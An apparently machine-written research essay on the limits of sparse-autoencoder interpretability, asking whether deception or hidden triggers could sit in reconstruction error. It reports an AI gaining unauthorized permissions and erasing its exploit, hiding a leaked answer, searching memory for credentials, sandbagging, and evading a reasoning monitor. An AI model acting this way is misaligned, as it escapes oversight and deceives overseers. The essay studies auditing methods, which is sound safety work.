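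Successful steering experiments are also weaker evidence for the graph than they seem. If attention patterns are frozen, changing one feature has almost the predicted effect on the next by construction, so only the effects further along test the graph. Researchers also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's output, because setting them to zero was not enough. This suggests that those features carried only part of the mechanism.

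### Equally good dictionaries that disagree

Even a perfect reconstruction can be compatible with many dictionaries. In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* showed in a proposition that the TopK rule allows infinitely many ways to exactly reconstruct a signal in the simplest case, where it varies along only one direction.

For example, suppose the signal is (12, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and value 12 reproduces it. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 10, because (6, 8) + (6, −8) = (12, 0). Many other symmetrical pairs would work too. TopK limits only the number of active features, so if it allows at least two, it doesn't favor any of these solutions. An L1 penalty favors the single feature, because its value is only 12, while the pair's values add up to 20.

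The pair also makes its features look more important than they are. Removing one of the two leaves (6, −8), which points in a direction the signal never took. The model's predictions may then get much worse, and a researcher might conclude that the removed feature represents something vital.

SAEs trained on real models show this pattern. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The paper split each important feature's contribution into the part along the dominant direction and the remainder. In four models, removing only the remainder caused 88% to 100% of the damage, as the example would predict. Adding an L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of the top 50 features with a close match from 6% to 95%, but sparsity and reconstruction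 error changed by less than 1%, so the error could not be used to tell stable dictionaries from unstable ones.

The dominant direction explains only part of the disagreement. With that direction removed before training, 73% to 99.5% of the most important features recurred in the affected models, but still only 44% to 68% of all dictionary features did.

If training stops when reconstruction error levels off, the features an SAE has learned may still vary with its random start. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between SAEs with different random starts kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at a cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility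 in Sparse Autoencoders* found that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can seem to have converged while agreement is still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the feature directions more similar, but agreement on when features are active and what they do improved more slowly.

Dictionaries with similar average scores can also recover different features. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) compared three dictionaries trained on data with 384 known features. Their average similarity to the true features differed by at most 0.0054, but 55% of the features were recovered by only one or two of the dictionaries. The test used a strict threshold for a match, and a looser one would show less disagreement. Still, whether a dictionary has a precise entry for a given concept can depend on its random initialization.

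Larger dictionaries do not seem to settle on a complete list. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features in one that had a close match in the other:

| Features in the dictionary | Features with a match | Share of the dictionary | Share of feature activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% |
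| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% |

Roughly half or more of the matching features at each size were copies of neurons. Starting the encoder from the neurons' own directions instead of random ones raised the share of encoder directions resembling a neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner.

### Whether features need to be unique

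A feature can be useful without being the only valid choice, just as two people can use different axes to describe the same locations on a map. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues that this accounts for much of the disagreement between SAEs. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in another SAE, but the low-dimensional subspaces they occupied as a group did. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had less effect and often responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

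The dominant direction accounts for much of the apparent conflict between this and the finding that the most important features in GPT-2 are the least stable. After *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removed that direction, in every model the ten most important features recurred more often than the average feature.

Better training can also reduce the disagreement. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* combined the features most likely to reappear into a new dictionary, which was more consistent and reconstructed the activations just as well. In October 2026, *Beyond SAEs* described a sparse-coding method whose groups of features were more consistent from run to run than a Matryoshka SAE's, although it showed this on an image model.

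An incomplete dictionary can still be informative. In one example from Shabalin and Piotrowski, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that each have several meanings. A transcoder combined small groups of neurons into features specific to red, which made the computation easier to understand.

The reply is convincing when a researcher has found a feature and confirmed its effect by intervening on the model, since the result doesn't depend on other dictionaries containing the same feature. It is less convincing when a dictionary has no feature for a concept, because another training run might have produced one. Dictionaries can also agree with each other and still be unfaithful to the model. In Olah's example, every transcoder trained on the repeated input could learn the same memorizing feature, and all of them would misrepresent the layer's computation.

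### Splitting up the weights

Some researchers try to avoid these problems by explaining a model's weights instead of imitating its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{T} + \Delta,$$

where each term U<sub>c</sub>V<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup> is a simple matrix called a subcomponent and Δ is whatever the subcomponents miss. The sum equals the original weights exactly. A separate neural network estimates which subcomponents matter on each token, and training tries to keep that number small.

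The method treats subcomponents as unimportant only if removing any combination of them, including all of them together, leaves the output almost unchanged. If it tested only the removal of all of them, two subcomponents with large, opposite effects could count as unimportant, because removing both has no effect. Training uses an adversarial search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

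Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, with an average of 205 on each token. They measured the loss without Δ and converted it into the share of the model's own training needed to reach the same loss:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss (nats) | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
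| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Any with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So Δ accounts for only a small part of the remainder. Most of the remainder is in subcomponents that the method found but labelled unimportant for the token. The GPT-4 dictionary described earlier left 10% after replacing a single layer, whereas this method decomposes all the attention and MLP weights, but the two models are too different for a fair comparison.

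The supposedly unimportant subcomponents can also change the model's output greatly in the wrong combination. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.8 nats after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, so these subcomponents are unimportant only against a limited search. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, because an unrestricted search can break even a faithful explanation by exploiting random noise.

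The method does avoid one weakness of dictionaries. Making the decomposition up to eight times larger left the number of subcomponents in use at about 6,500 to 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their extra features. The method also splits up attention layers, including computations spread over several heads. It has not yet been shown to work on a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

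### Training models to be readable

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they mean-ablated as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

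The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This mechanism suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly, and the model did make that error. Predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a low error on familiar inputs.

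Weight-sparse models take less work to explain, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

The small circuits can also be misleading. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reproduced the main result on simple English stories, then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had never learned this task, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed it with more than 95% accuracy. A circuit for the sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

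Some circuits also generalized differently from the model. The author pruned one model 100 times on sentences about two people of different genders, where the task was to choose "him" or "her" for the first person. A circuit can succeed on these sentences by always choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender. Many of the pruned circuits apparently did this, because they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases. The author attributes the problem to the pruning method, not to weight-sparse training. The pruning used zero ablation, which may have made the problem worse than mean ablation would have. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems when pruning graphs built with that method.

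Most individual weights in these models also remain unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used an automated method to describe when each weight matters. It found interpretable descriptions for at most 20% to 30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss, compared with 0% to 3% in ordinary models.

To explain an existing model, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In early tests, changing a readable node in the sparse model and translating the change into the existing model shifted the existing model's predictions in the expected direction. But each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder, so it has its own reconstruction error.

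## Whether safety-relevant computation could be in the residual

Suppose an auditor reads every feature that becomes active in a model over thousands of tests and finds nothing suspicious. The argument for doubting that result has three premises and a conclusion:

- The residual has room for a signal that matters for safety, such as whether the model is being tested.
- Later layers can read such a signal.
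- Nothing in a dictionary's training ensures that the dictionary captures it.
- A clean reading of the features therefore doesn't show that the model is clean.

The conclusion limits what the auditor can infer from the reading. It gives no reason to think that a particular model has a hidden aim, because the premises could all be true of a harmless model.

### Room for a signal

Take an activation with 4,000 dimensions and a total variance of 1. If a dictionary leaves 10% of the variance unexplained and the error is spread evenly, each direction holds an error variance of 0.1/4,000, which gives a standard deviation of 0.005. Now suppose the model stores a yes-or-no signal along one direction, as +a for yes and −a for no. If the signal holds 0.1% of the total variance, a is the square root of 0.001, or about 0.032, and

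$$\frac{a}{\sigma} = \frac{\sqrt{0.001}}{\sqrt{0.1/4000}} \approx 6.3.$$

Both answers are more than six standard deviations from zero. If the error follows a normal distribution, a later layer that uses only the sign would be wrong about once in 8 billion readings. Yet a dictionary that learned this signal would reduce its unexplained variance only from 10% to 9.9%.

Real error has more variance along some directions than others. Along a direction with ten times the average error variance, the same signal would be only two standard deviations from zero, and a sign check would fail on about 2% of readings. The signal would be easier to detect along a direction with below-average variance than if the error were spread evenly.

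The example also assumes that the explained part of the activation varies little along the signal's direction. Later layers receive the whole activation, and if its variance were spread evenly across directions, the signal would again be only two standard deviations from zero. But real activations concentrate much of their variance in relatively few directions, so a small signal could stand out along a direction with little variance.

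A signal this common would probably get a dictionary entry anyway. If 65,000 entries together explain 90% of the variance, the average entry explains about 0.0014%, so this signal would account for as much variance as about 70 average entries. A rare signal is much easier to miss. Suppose the signal is 2a on one token in a million and zero on the rest. "On" and "off" are as far apart as "yes" and "no" were before, but the signal now accounts for only about 0.0000004% of the total variance. A trigger for rare misbehaviour could look like this, and missing it would have no noticeable effect on any measure of average error.

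### Whether later layers can read it

A neuron in a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with its own weights, so it can respond to any direction, whether or not a dictionary includes it. Later layers do respond to reconstruction error as a whole, but some of that effect comes from distortions the dictionary adds, so it doesn't show that the model stores and uses a particular signal in the error.

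Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a behaviour suppressed by controlling SAE features could return through the part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained. Later layers can therefore act on content outside the dictionary. This does not establish whether models ordinarily use that content for anything that matters to safety.

### What training keeps in the dictionary

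Ameisen and colleagues trained their cross-layer transcoders with the same two loss terms as an SAE, which penalize squared error and feature activity. Neither term depends on what the model uses an activation for. The loss therefore treats a signal that marks the end of a clause the same as one that marks the presence of an overseer, if they have the same size and frequency.

The loss therefore favours common features over rare ones, but even common features can be missing from the dictionary. In the artificial tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Matryoshka SAEs recovered somewhat more features of middling frequency than other types did, but missed some of the most common ones. In the theoretical analysis by Cui and colleagues, an SAE shrinks a feature's value more when more features interfere with it, and in severe cases the feature vanishes, so an important feature could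 be lost as easily as a trivial one.

Training SAEs end to end, to preserve the model's outputs, helps only partly. This training favours features that affect predictions on the training text, but a signal that matters only in rare situations has little effect on the average loss, so the SAE may still leave it in the residual.

Ordinary training doesn't push safety-relevant computation out of the dictionary, because the model usually learns its representations before anyone trains a dictionary on them. That could change if developers used the dictionary's features to train the model. A model penalized whenever a "deception" feature was active could become less deceptive, or it could learn to represent deception in a way that the feature doesn't detect.

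In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal, although it sometimes fixed training problems that the features had revealed. Such fixes could create a weaker form of the pressure that direct training on the activations would create, because problems that did not show up in the features would be less likely to be fixed.

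### A refusal that could not be traced

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the residual contained a computation that mattered for safety. A user asked for an Office macro that searches for passwords, and disguised the request by scrambling letters and mixing upper and lower case. The model refused. The attribution graph showed refusal-related features active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how those words led to the refusal.

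Ameisen and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the prompt is very different from typical text. An auditor worried about disguised requests therefore can't rely much on a low average error on ordinary text.

This example covers only one prompt, and the missing step was the model recognizing a harmful request, not concealing anything. The features also correctly captured the refusal. But the graph would reveal just as little about those words if the model had complied, and an auditor would then have no refusal features to prompt a closer look.

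### Harmful intent after reconstruction

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much information about harmful intent an SAE's reconstruction preserves. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to stop a model from refusing) to some harmful prompts. They also rewrote some prompts as harmless requests that contained the same text, for example by asking only how many words it had. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewrites not used in training.

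They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A plain linear probe on the activation scored about 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature failed to fit even the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features did nearly as well as the plain probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but clearly worse on the new ones.

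The weaker results with a few features could simply mean that harmful intent is spread over many of them. Smith and colleagues therefore also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which includes the contribution of every active feature. Compared with a probe on the original activation, its score fell by the following amounts:

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | New prompts |
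|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the new prompts, the Gemma Scope reconstruction raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. An auditor who tested only familiar kinds of prompt would have seen almost none of this loss.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard relevant information, which is the most natural reading of the result, but the test doesn't fully establish it. The reconstruction might still contain the information but make it harder for a probe to tell real signs of harmful intent from patterns that happen to match the training prompts. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would help distinguish these explanations. The result also doesn't show that Gemma uses the direction the plain probe found.

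Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the weaker results of SAE probes in general. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAEs may lack some of the relevant concepts or learn them badly. The SAEs may also represent misleading patterns just as well as the real signal, so a probe would be no more likely to rely on the signal than on those patterns. Of these, only missing or badly learned concepts would place the relevant information in the residual.

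The SAEs did help reveal that only the harmless dataset contained questions, because one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Removing such clues from the data probably also made the plain probe more reliable on new prompts.

Other work on probes is also discouraging, though less informative about the residual. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAE probes sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. Poor performance from an SAE probe shows only that the features are less useful for the task, whereas poor performance from a probe on the full reconstruction suggests that the reconstruction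 is missing information.

### Deception features that stayed inactive

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, reported that features labelled as deception rarely activated when models lied strategically. They had 38 models play a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions, and every model lied at least once. The prompt told the model to care only about winning, made it the secret leader of one faction and had another player demand to know its allegiance.

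In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies examined. But a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active, so the dictionary captured something relevant.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also turned deception-related features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying. When they turned down a feature for bananas in the same way, the model stopped mentioning bananas.

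The missing computation could be in the residual, but there are at least two other explanations. The labels might be wrong, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge, or a feature labelled "deception" might respond to text about deception but not to a player bluffing in a game whose rules encourage it. The results don't distinguish between them.

A second experiment suggests that labels are part of the problem. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama and found that overall patterns of feature activity, analyzed without labels, separated cases in which the model made the trade from cases in which it refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions", so these features may have reflected the topic of the text rather than dishonesty. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary, and the number of games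 per model ranged from 2 to 30.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a mixed result for models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. One team trained some models to do this on certain evaluations, and another team tried to identify them. After the game, the researchers applied SAEs to two of the sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active, which could be taken as weak evidence of sandbagging.

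In Cedar, a feature described as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong was more active on evaluations than in ordinary conversation. But it was not among the most active features, and its strength was only weakly related to how much the model underperformed. In the unmodified model, the most active feature on evaluations was about explaining refusals, although the model wasn't refusing anything, so an auditor could have wrongly flagged it as underperforming. The researchers were divided on whether SAEs would have helped during the game.

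Probes on whole activations have no reconstruction error, but they can still miss this behaviour. During the game, the auditing team used such probes to look for deception. The probes gave strong signals on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but failed on Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. So when a dictionary shows nothing suspicious, the relevant computation may be in the residual, or it may be in a form that the auditor doesn't recognize.

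### Hidden behaviour that dictionaries revealed

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked human teams to discover what it was. SAEs helped auditors find the objective in this test, which is the best known of its kind. The argument that safety-relevant computation could be in the residual would be stronger if dictionaries regularly missed such planted objectives.

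*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its runs, and in 42% when researchers combined the findings of many agents working in parallel. Interpretability and training-data search were key to these successes.

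The test shows that a dictionary can reveal a hidden objective. But the success rate was low even on a model known to have one, so failing to find a hidden objective in another model is weak evidence that it has none. The researchers also used the same game to develop the agent, and they caution that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise in real models.

Success may also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour, a method inspired by the hidden-objective study, and others on example conversations. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

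An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to generate varied openings for the target model to continue.

Tools that examine the model's internals helped mainly with the models trained on documents, and only after the weaker training against confessions. They raised the average success rate in that group from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs gave little benefit on any group, so their success in the hidden-objective study may not be typical.

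This is still not evidence that the planted behaviours were in the residual. The SAE tool displayed the most active features at one layer on 50 generic prompts, and a secret political loyalty might not affect the model's activations on such prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents sometimes ignored useful tools, failed to separate signal from noise, or formed no hypothesis despite good evidence.

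The choice of dictionaries may have limited both studies. Sheshadri and colleagues and the sandbagging researchers used SAEs that Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.3 70B before anyone planted the behaviours. If the later training created a new direction, the dictionary would have had no entry for it, and at least part of it would have ended up in the error. Neither study tested this, but training a new dictionary on the altered model would show how much it matters.

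The results for Claude Mythos Preview, where the behaviour was not planted, are more favourable to dictionaries. Anthropic examined two cases in which early versions of the model broke a rule and covered it up. In one, the model used a configuration file to gain permissions it was not meant to have, and designed the exploit to remove itself afterwards. Features for concealed or deceptive actions were active while it wrote part of the exploit, and features for strategic manipulation were active during the cleanup.

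In the other case, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task and used it without saying so. It widened its confidence interval so that its answer would not look suspiciously precise. Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active while it did this.

These cases suggest that some of the features labeled as deception-related in *The Secret Agenda* stayed inactive because those labels were unreliable. To monitor training, Anthropic chose features by comparing pairs of texts that differed in one concept, such as deception, and added others it noticed during its investigations. This is a better way to find a relevant feature than searching for the word "deception" in automatically written labels.

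Two cases are too few to show how often the features would miss a cover-up. Anthropic also used features to monitor training on a larger scale, by flagging transcripts in which a feature was unusually active. This is a good way to find examples of features that work, but it can't detect misbehaviour during which all the monitored features stay inactive.

No concerning features were active when the model first wrote the search query that exposed the answer, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the exposure was accidental. The inference is reasonable because features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active as soon as the answer appeared, so the dictionary could detect the relevant concepts in that transcript. An auditor who finds no active deception features anywhere in a model usually has no comparable evidence that those features would have become active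 if the model had been deceptive.

Peng and colleagues' distinction between known and unknown concepts may explain why the probe results were poor and the audits more successful. The probes were trained to detect harmful intent, a concept known in advance, while the audits had to discover a hidden objective. A dictionary can help auditors find leads even if it loses information.

### Whether a plan could avoid common concepts

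Another objection to the residual argument is that a sustained plan is much more complicated than a yes-or-no signal. A model carrying out a plan to deceive its overseers over a long task would need to track who was watching, what they knew, what it had already said and when to act. Dictionaries usually have features for common concepts like these. The plan would also have to affect ordinary tasks such as writing code or answering questions.

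Suppose a plan needs ten concepts and the dictionary has a 40% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is about 1 in 10,000. This is a good reason to doubt that a long, explicit plan could run entirely in the residual.

The dictionary's misses may not be independent, though. It failed on almost all the unusual words in the scrambled request, so an unusual context could also make it miss many of a plan's concepts at once.

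Detecting the concepts in a plan is also easier than detecting the plan itself. A feature for avoiding suspicion can be active because the model is avoiding suspicion, reading about someone who is, or writing a story. Anthropic had to remove groups of flagged transcripts in which features were active for innocent reasons like these. A dangerous case might differ from a harmless one by a single fact, such as whether the model is describing its own intentions. The signal for that fact could be small enough to end up in the residual even if every common concept in the plan had a feature.

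Some harmful behaviour also requires no planning at the time. Training could leave a model with a simple rule, such as performing badly on one kind of test, and Oak behaved roughly like this. To follow such a rule, the model only has to recognize the situation and change its output. That computation is much more like the signal in the 4,000-dimensional example than like a long plan.

The abilities of current models provide some independent evidence about long plans. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a harmful side task without being noticed by a monitor that could read its written reasoning. It succeeded in only about 4% to 5% of attempts. The company was moderately confident that if the model were coherently misaligned, it could not keep secrets well enough to evade Anthropic's alignment assessment.

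That was still the highest rate Anthropic had measured at the time. The model did better than earlier ones because it left the side task out of its written reasoning, so at least some of its work on that task was not visible in the text. As models get better at this, monitoring what they write will reveal less, so their activations will matter more.

### What could be there and what has been found there

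The three premises are sound enough to support the claim that safety-relevant computation could be in the residual. A small signal could be there, later layers could read it, and ordinary dictionary training would not reliably capture it. The argument is strongest for rare triggers and for small facts that change the meaning of common concepts, and weakest for long plans that draw on many concepts.

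Researchers have found much less than this in the residual. The scrambled request shows that part of the path from a harmful prompt to a refusal can be hidden in the residual, and the probe results suggest that dictionaries lose some information about harmful intent. None of these studies found a hidden aim in the reconstruction error, but they provide little evidence against one, because most examined features and not the error itself.

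Models with planted behaviours would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a probe on the error vectors alone to predict when the behaviour will occur, then remove the direction the probe finds and check whether the behaviour stops. If both steps worked with a dictionary trained after the behaviour was planted, this would show that the dictionary had missed something the model uses. If the steps failed across many kinds of planted behaviour, the residual argument would be less worrying in practice.

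Instead of searching the residual, a developer could remove it by running the model with only the dictionary's reconstructions, so that the error could not influence later layers. The GPT-4 dictionary described earlier suggests that this could greatly reduce the model's performance. Even if the model still performed well, the remaining features could carry information that the auditor doesn't understand, either in their exact values or because their meanings differ slightly from their labels.

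## How small the residual must be for a trustworthy verdict

How much of a model's computation an auditor can leave unexplained depends on the claim. A claim that the model has a certain mechanism concerns only the part the auditor has identified. To claim that certain features account for an output, the auditor has to compare the explained part of that computation with the rest. A claim that the model has no hidden aim covers the whole model, including the residual.

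### Three kinds of verdict

Researchers can show that a mechanism is present even when most of the computation around it is unexplained. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated induction heads, which do the kind of copying seen in the "Aunt Sally" example, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Participants estimated that replacing these heads with code for strict induction would recover only about 10% to 20% of the increase in loss caused by ablating them. Neel Nanda still took the heads as evidence that models have real structure. A sceptic replied that models contain no induction heads, if the term means heads that induction explains well. They can both be right, because these heads can perform induction even if it accounts for only a small part of what they do.

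An intervention can confirm that a mechanism is present without explaining the rest of the layer. In one coding session, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview searched a running process's memory for credentials it lacked. Anthropic found that a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active, and varied its strength. Suppressing the feature led the model to pursue the task by ordinary means. Moderately amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. The feature therefore affects the behaviour, whatever else the activations contain. Anthropic suggests that it represents both the risky action and a negative connotation, but unexplained computation could change that interpretation.

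To claim that features account for an output, an auditor has to compare the features' contribution with the error's contribution on the same prompt. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 4 higher than the logit for "no". If the features contribute 3 and the error 1, the features alone would produce the answer, and they supply three-quarters of the difference. If the features contribute −1 and the error 5, the features push towards "no" and cannot explain the output, however good their labels are. The average error on other text doesn't distinguish these cases.

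The unexplained share also depends on how specific the explanation is. Nanda's example in the debate was a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying by lowering the probability of words the model would otherwise repeat. Restricting the head to this general behaviour preserved 77% of its effect on the loss, but a more specific explanation preserved only 30% to 40%.

In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), an anomaly detector had an AUROC of 0.872 with an image model's full activations and 0.837 with only the SAE's reconstruction. Since chance is 0.5, the features supplied about 90% of the detector's advantage over chance. That would support a claim that the features account for most of the detector's performance, but not that nothing else contributes.

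A verdict that something is absent is easier to support if it covers only part of a model. In a comment on the 2023 debate, John Wentworth suggested looking for a small set of variables that almost completely determine some later part of the model. Finding them would rule out other influences on that part, even if nobody yet understood how the variables worked. He thought this would need a precision of about 99%, or many more nines if a lot of information is involved, and proposed analysing the residual repeatedly until explanations reached that level. Rohin Shah replied that researchers had tried this, and that a circuit must include a large fraction of the model to recover 99% of the loss. The attribution graphs of 2025 are consistent with Shah's reply, since pruning them to a readable size left much more of the computation unexplained.

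### What an average can rule out

Suppose a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and a dictionary that misses it raises the loss on each of those tokens by D nats. If the loss on all other tokens changes by an average of r, the measured gap is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = pD + (1-p)\,r.$$

If a behaviour occurs on one token in a million (p) and failing to capture it adds 10 nats of loss on each of those tokens (D), the failure adds 0.00001 nats to the average loss. A typical gap of 0.1 nats is 10,000 times as large, so the gap can't show whether the dictionary captured the behaviour. Yet a model that writes a billion tokens a day would show the behaviour about 1,000 times a day.

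An auditor might respond by requiring a gap smaller than pD. But r can be negative, because a reconstruction sometimes improves predictions by accident, so even a gap of zero would not rule the behaviour out. KL divergence gives a real bound because it is never negative. If its average over all tokens is K, the fraction p of tokens on which it reaches D or more satisfies

$$p \le \frac{K}{D}.$$

An average of 0.1 nats therefore still allows changes of 10 nats or more on up to 1% of tokens. Lowering that limit to one token in a million would require an average of 0.00001 nats. If each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, as in the earlier example, that gap is equivalent to keeping 99.99% of the compute, compared with the 10% that the GPT-4 dictionary kept.

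A change of much less than 10 nats can also matter. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, and the reconstruction reverses them, the KL divergence is 1.8 nats. The average divergence would have to be below 0.0000018 nats to limit such reversals to one token in a million.

These bounds apply to the true average, which auditors must estimate from a sample. The chance that N independent tokens include no case of the behaviour is about e<sup>−pN</sup>, so a sample needs about 3/p tokens for a 95% chance of including at least one. Detecting the behaviour through its effect on the average takes far more tokens. The table assumes that D is 10, that the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tokens, and that detection requires an effect of at least two standard errors.

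| Share of tokens affected | Effect on mean loss (nats) | Tokens needed to include a case | Tokens needed to detect it in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 300,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 3 million | 10 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000001 | 3 billion | 10 quadrillion |

Real samples need to be even larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent. If the behaviour spans whole conversations, the number of conversations matters more than the number of tokens.

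No sample is large enough if the behaviour depends on a trigger that never appears in the test text, such as a secret phrase. A model could also try to avoid detection by acting at random and so rarely that the action occurs in deployment but not in a much smaller test. Anthropic checks for this ability by asking models to take a harmless action, such as using a variable named "foo", 1% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview took the action in 18 of 4,000 samples when the prompt suggested a way to generate randomness, in 2 of 4,000 when the prompt contained a random identifier, and never when it had to find its own source of randomness.

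Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a similar pattern. Current models therefore seem bad at acting rarely on purpose, although finding no cases in 4,000 samples is compatible with a rate of about 1 in 1,300. A model that responds to a trigger doesn't need randomness, so the result is not evidence against triggers.

### Competing standards

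On the strictest view, an absence verdict requires an explanation that accounts for all of the loss on every possible input. A model might behave as a helpful assistant except when it has a real chance to seize power. The explanation "it behaves as a helpful assistant" would then account for all of the loss on any test without such a chance. Testers cannot list the inputs that would offer one, so they would have to cover every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts of just ten tokens, so nobody could meet this standard by testing.

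A good reply is that the share of loss explained is meant as a proxy for how much of a model's machinery people understand, not as a way to detect dangerous models. The description "it behaves as a helpful assistant" explains none of that machinery. An explanation of the internals could reveal a step that checks for a chance to seize power, even if no such chance arose during testing. The machinery behind a hidden aim would probably also run on many ordinary inputs, so anyone who could explain 99.9% of the model's loss in understandable terms would probably have to explain that machinery too.

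This reply is more convincing for a model that often reasons about its aim than for a planted trigger, which may do nothing on ordinary text and so account for none of the loss there. One of the sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argued that even a complete explanation might not be enough. If the explanation were a huge program whose parts each made sense, unexpected interactions between those parts could still produce scheming.

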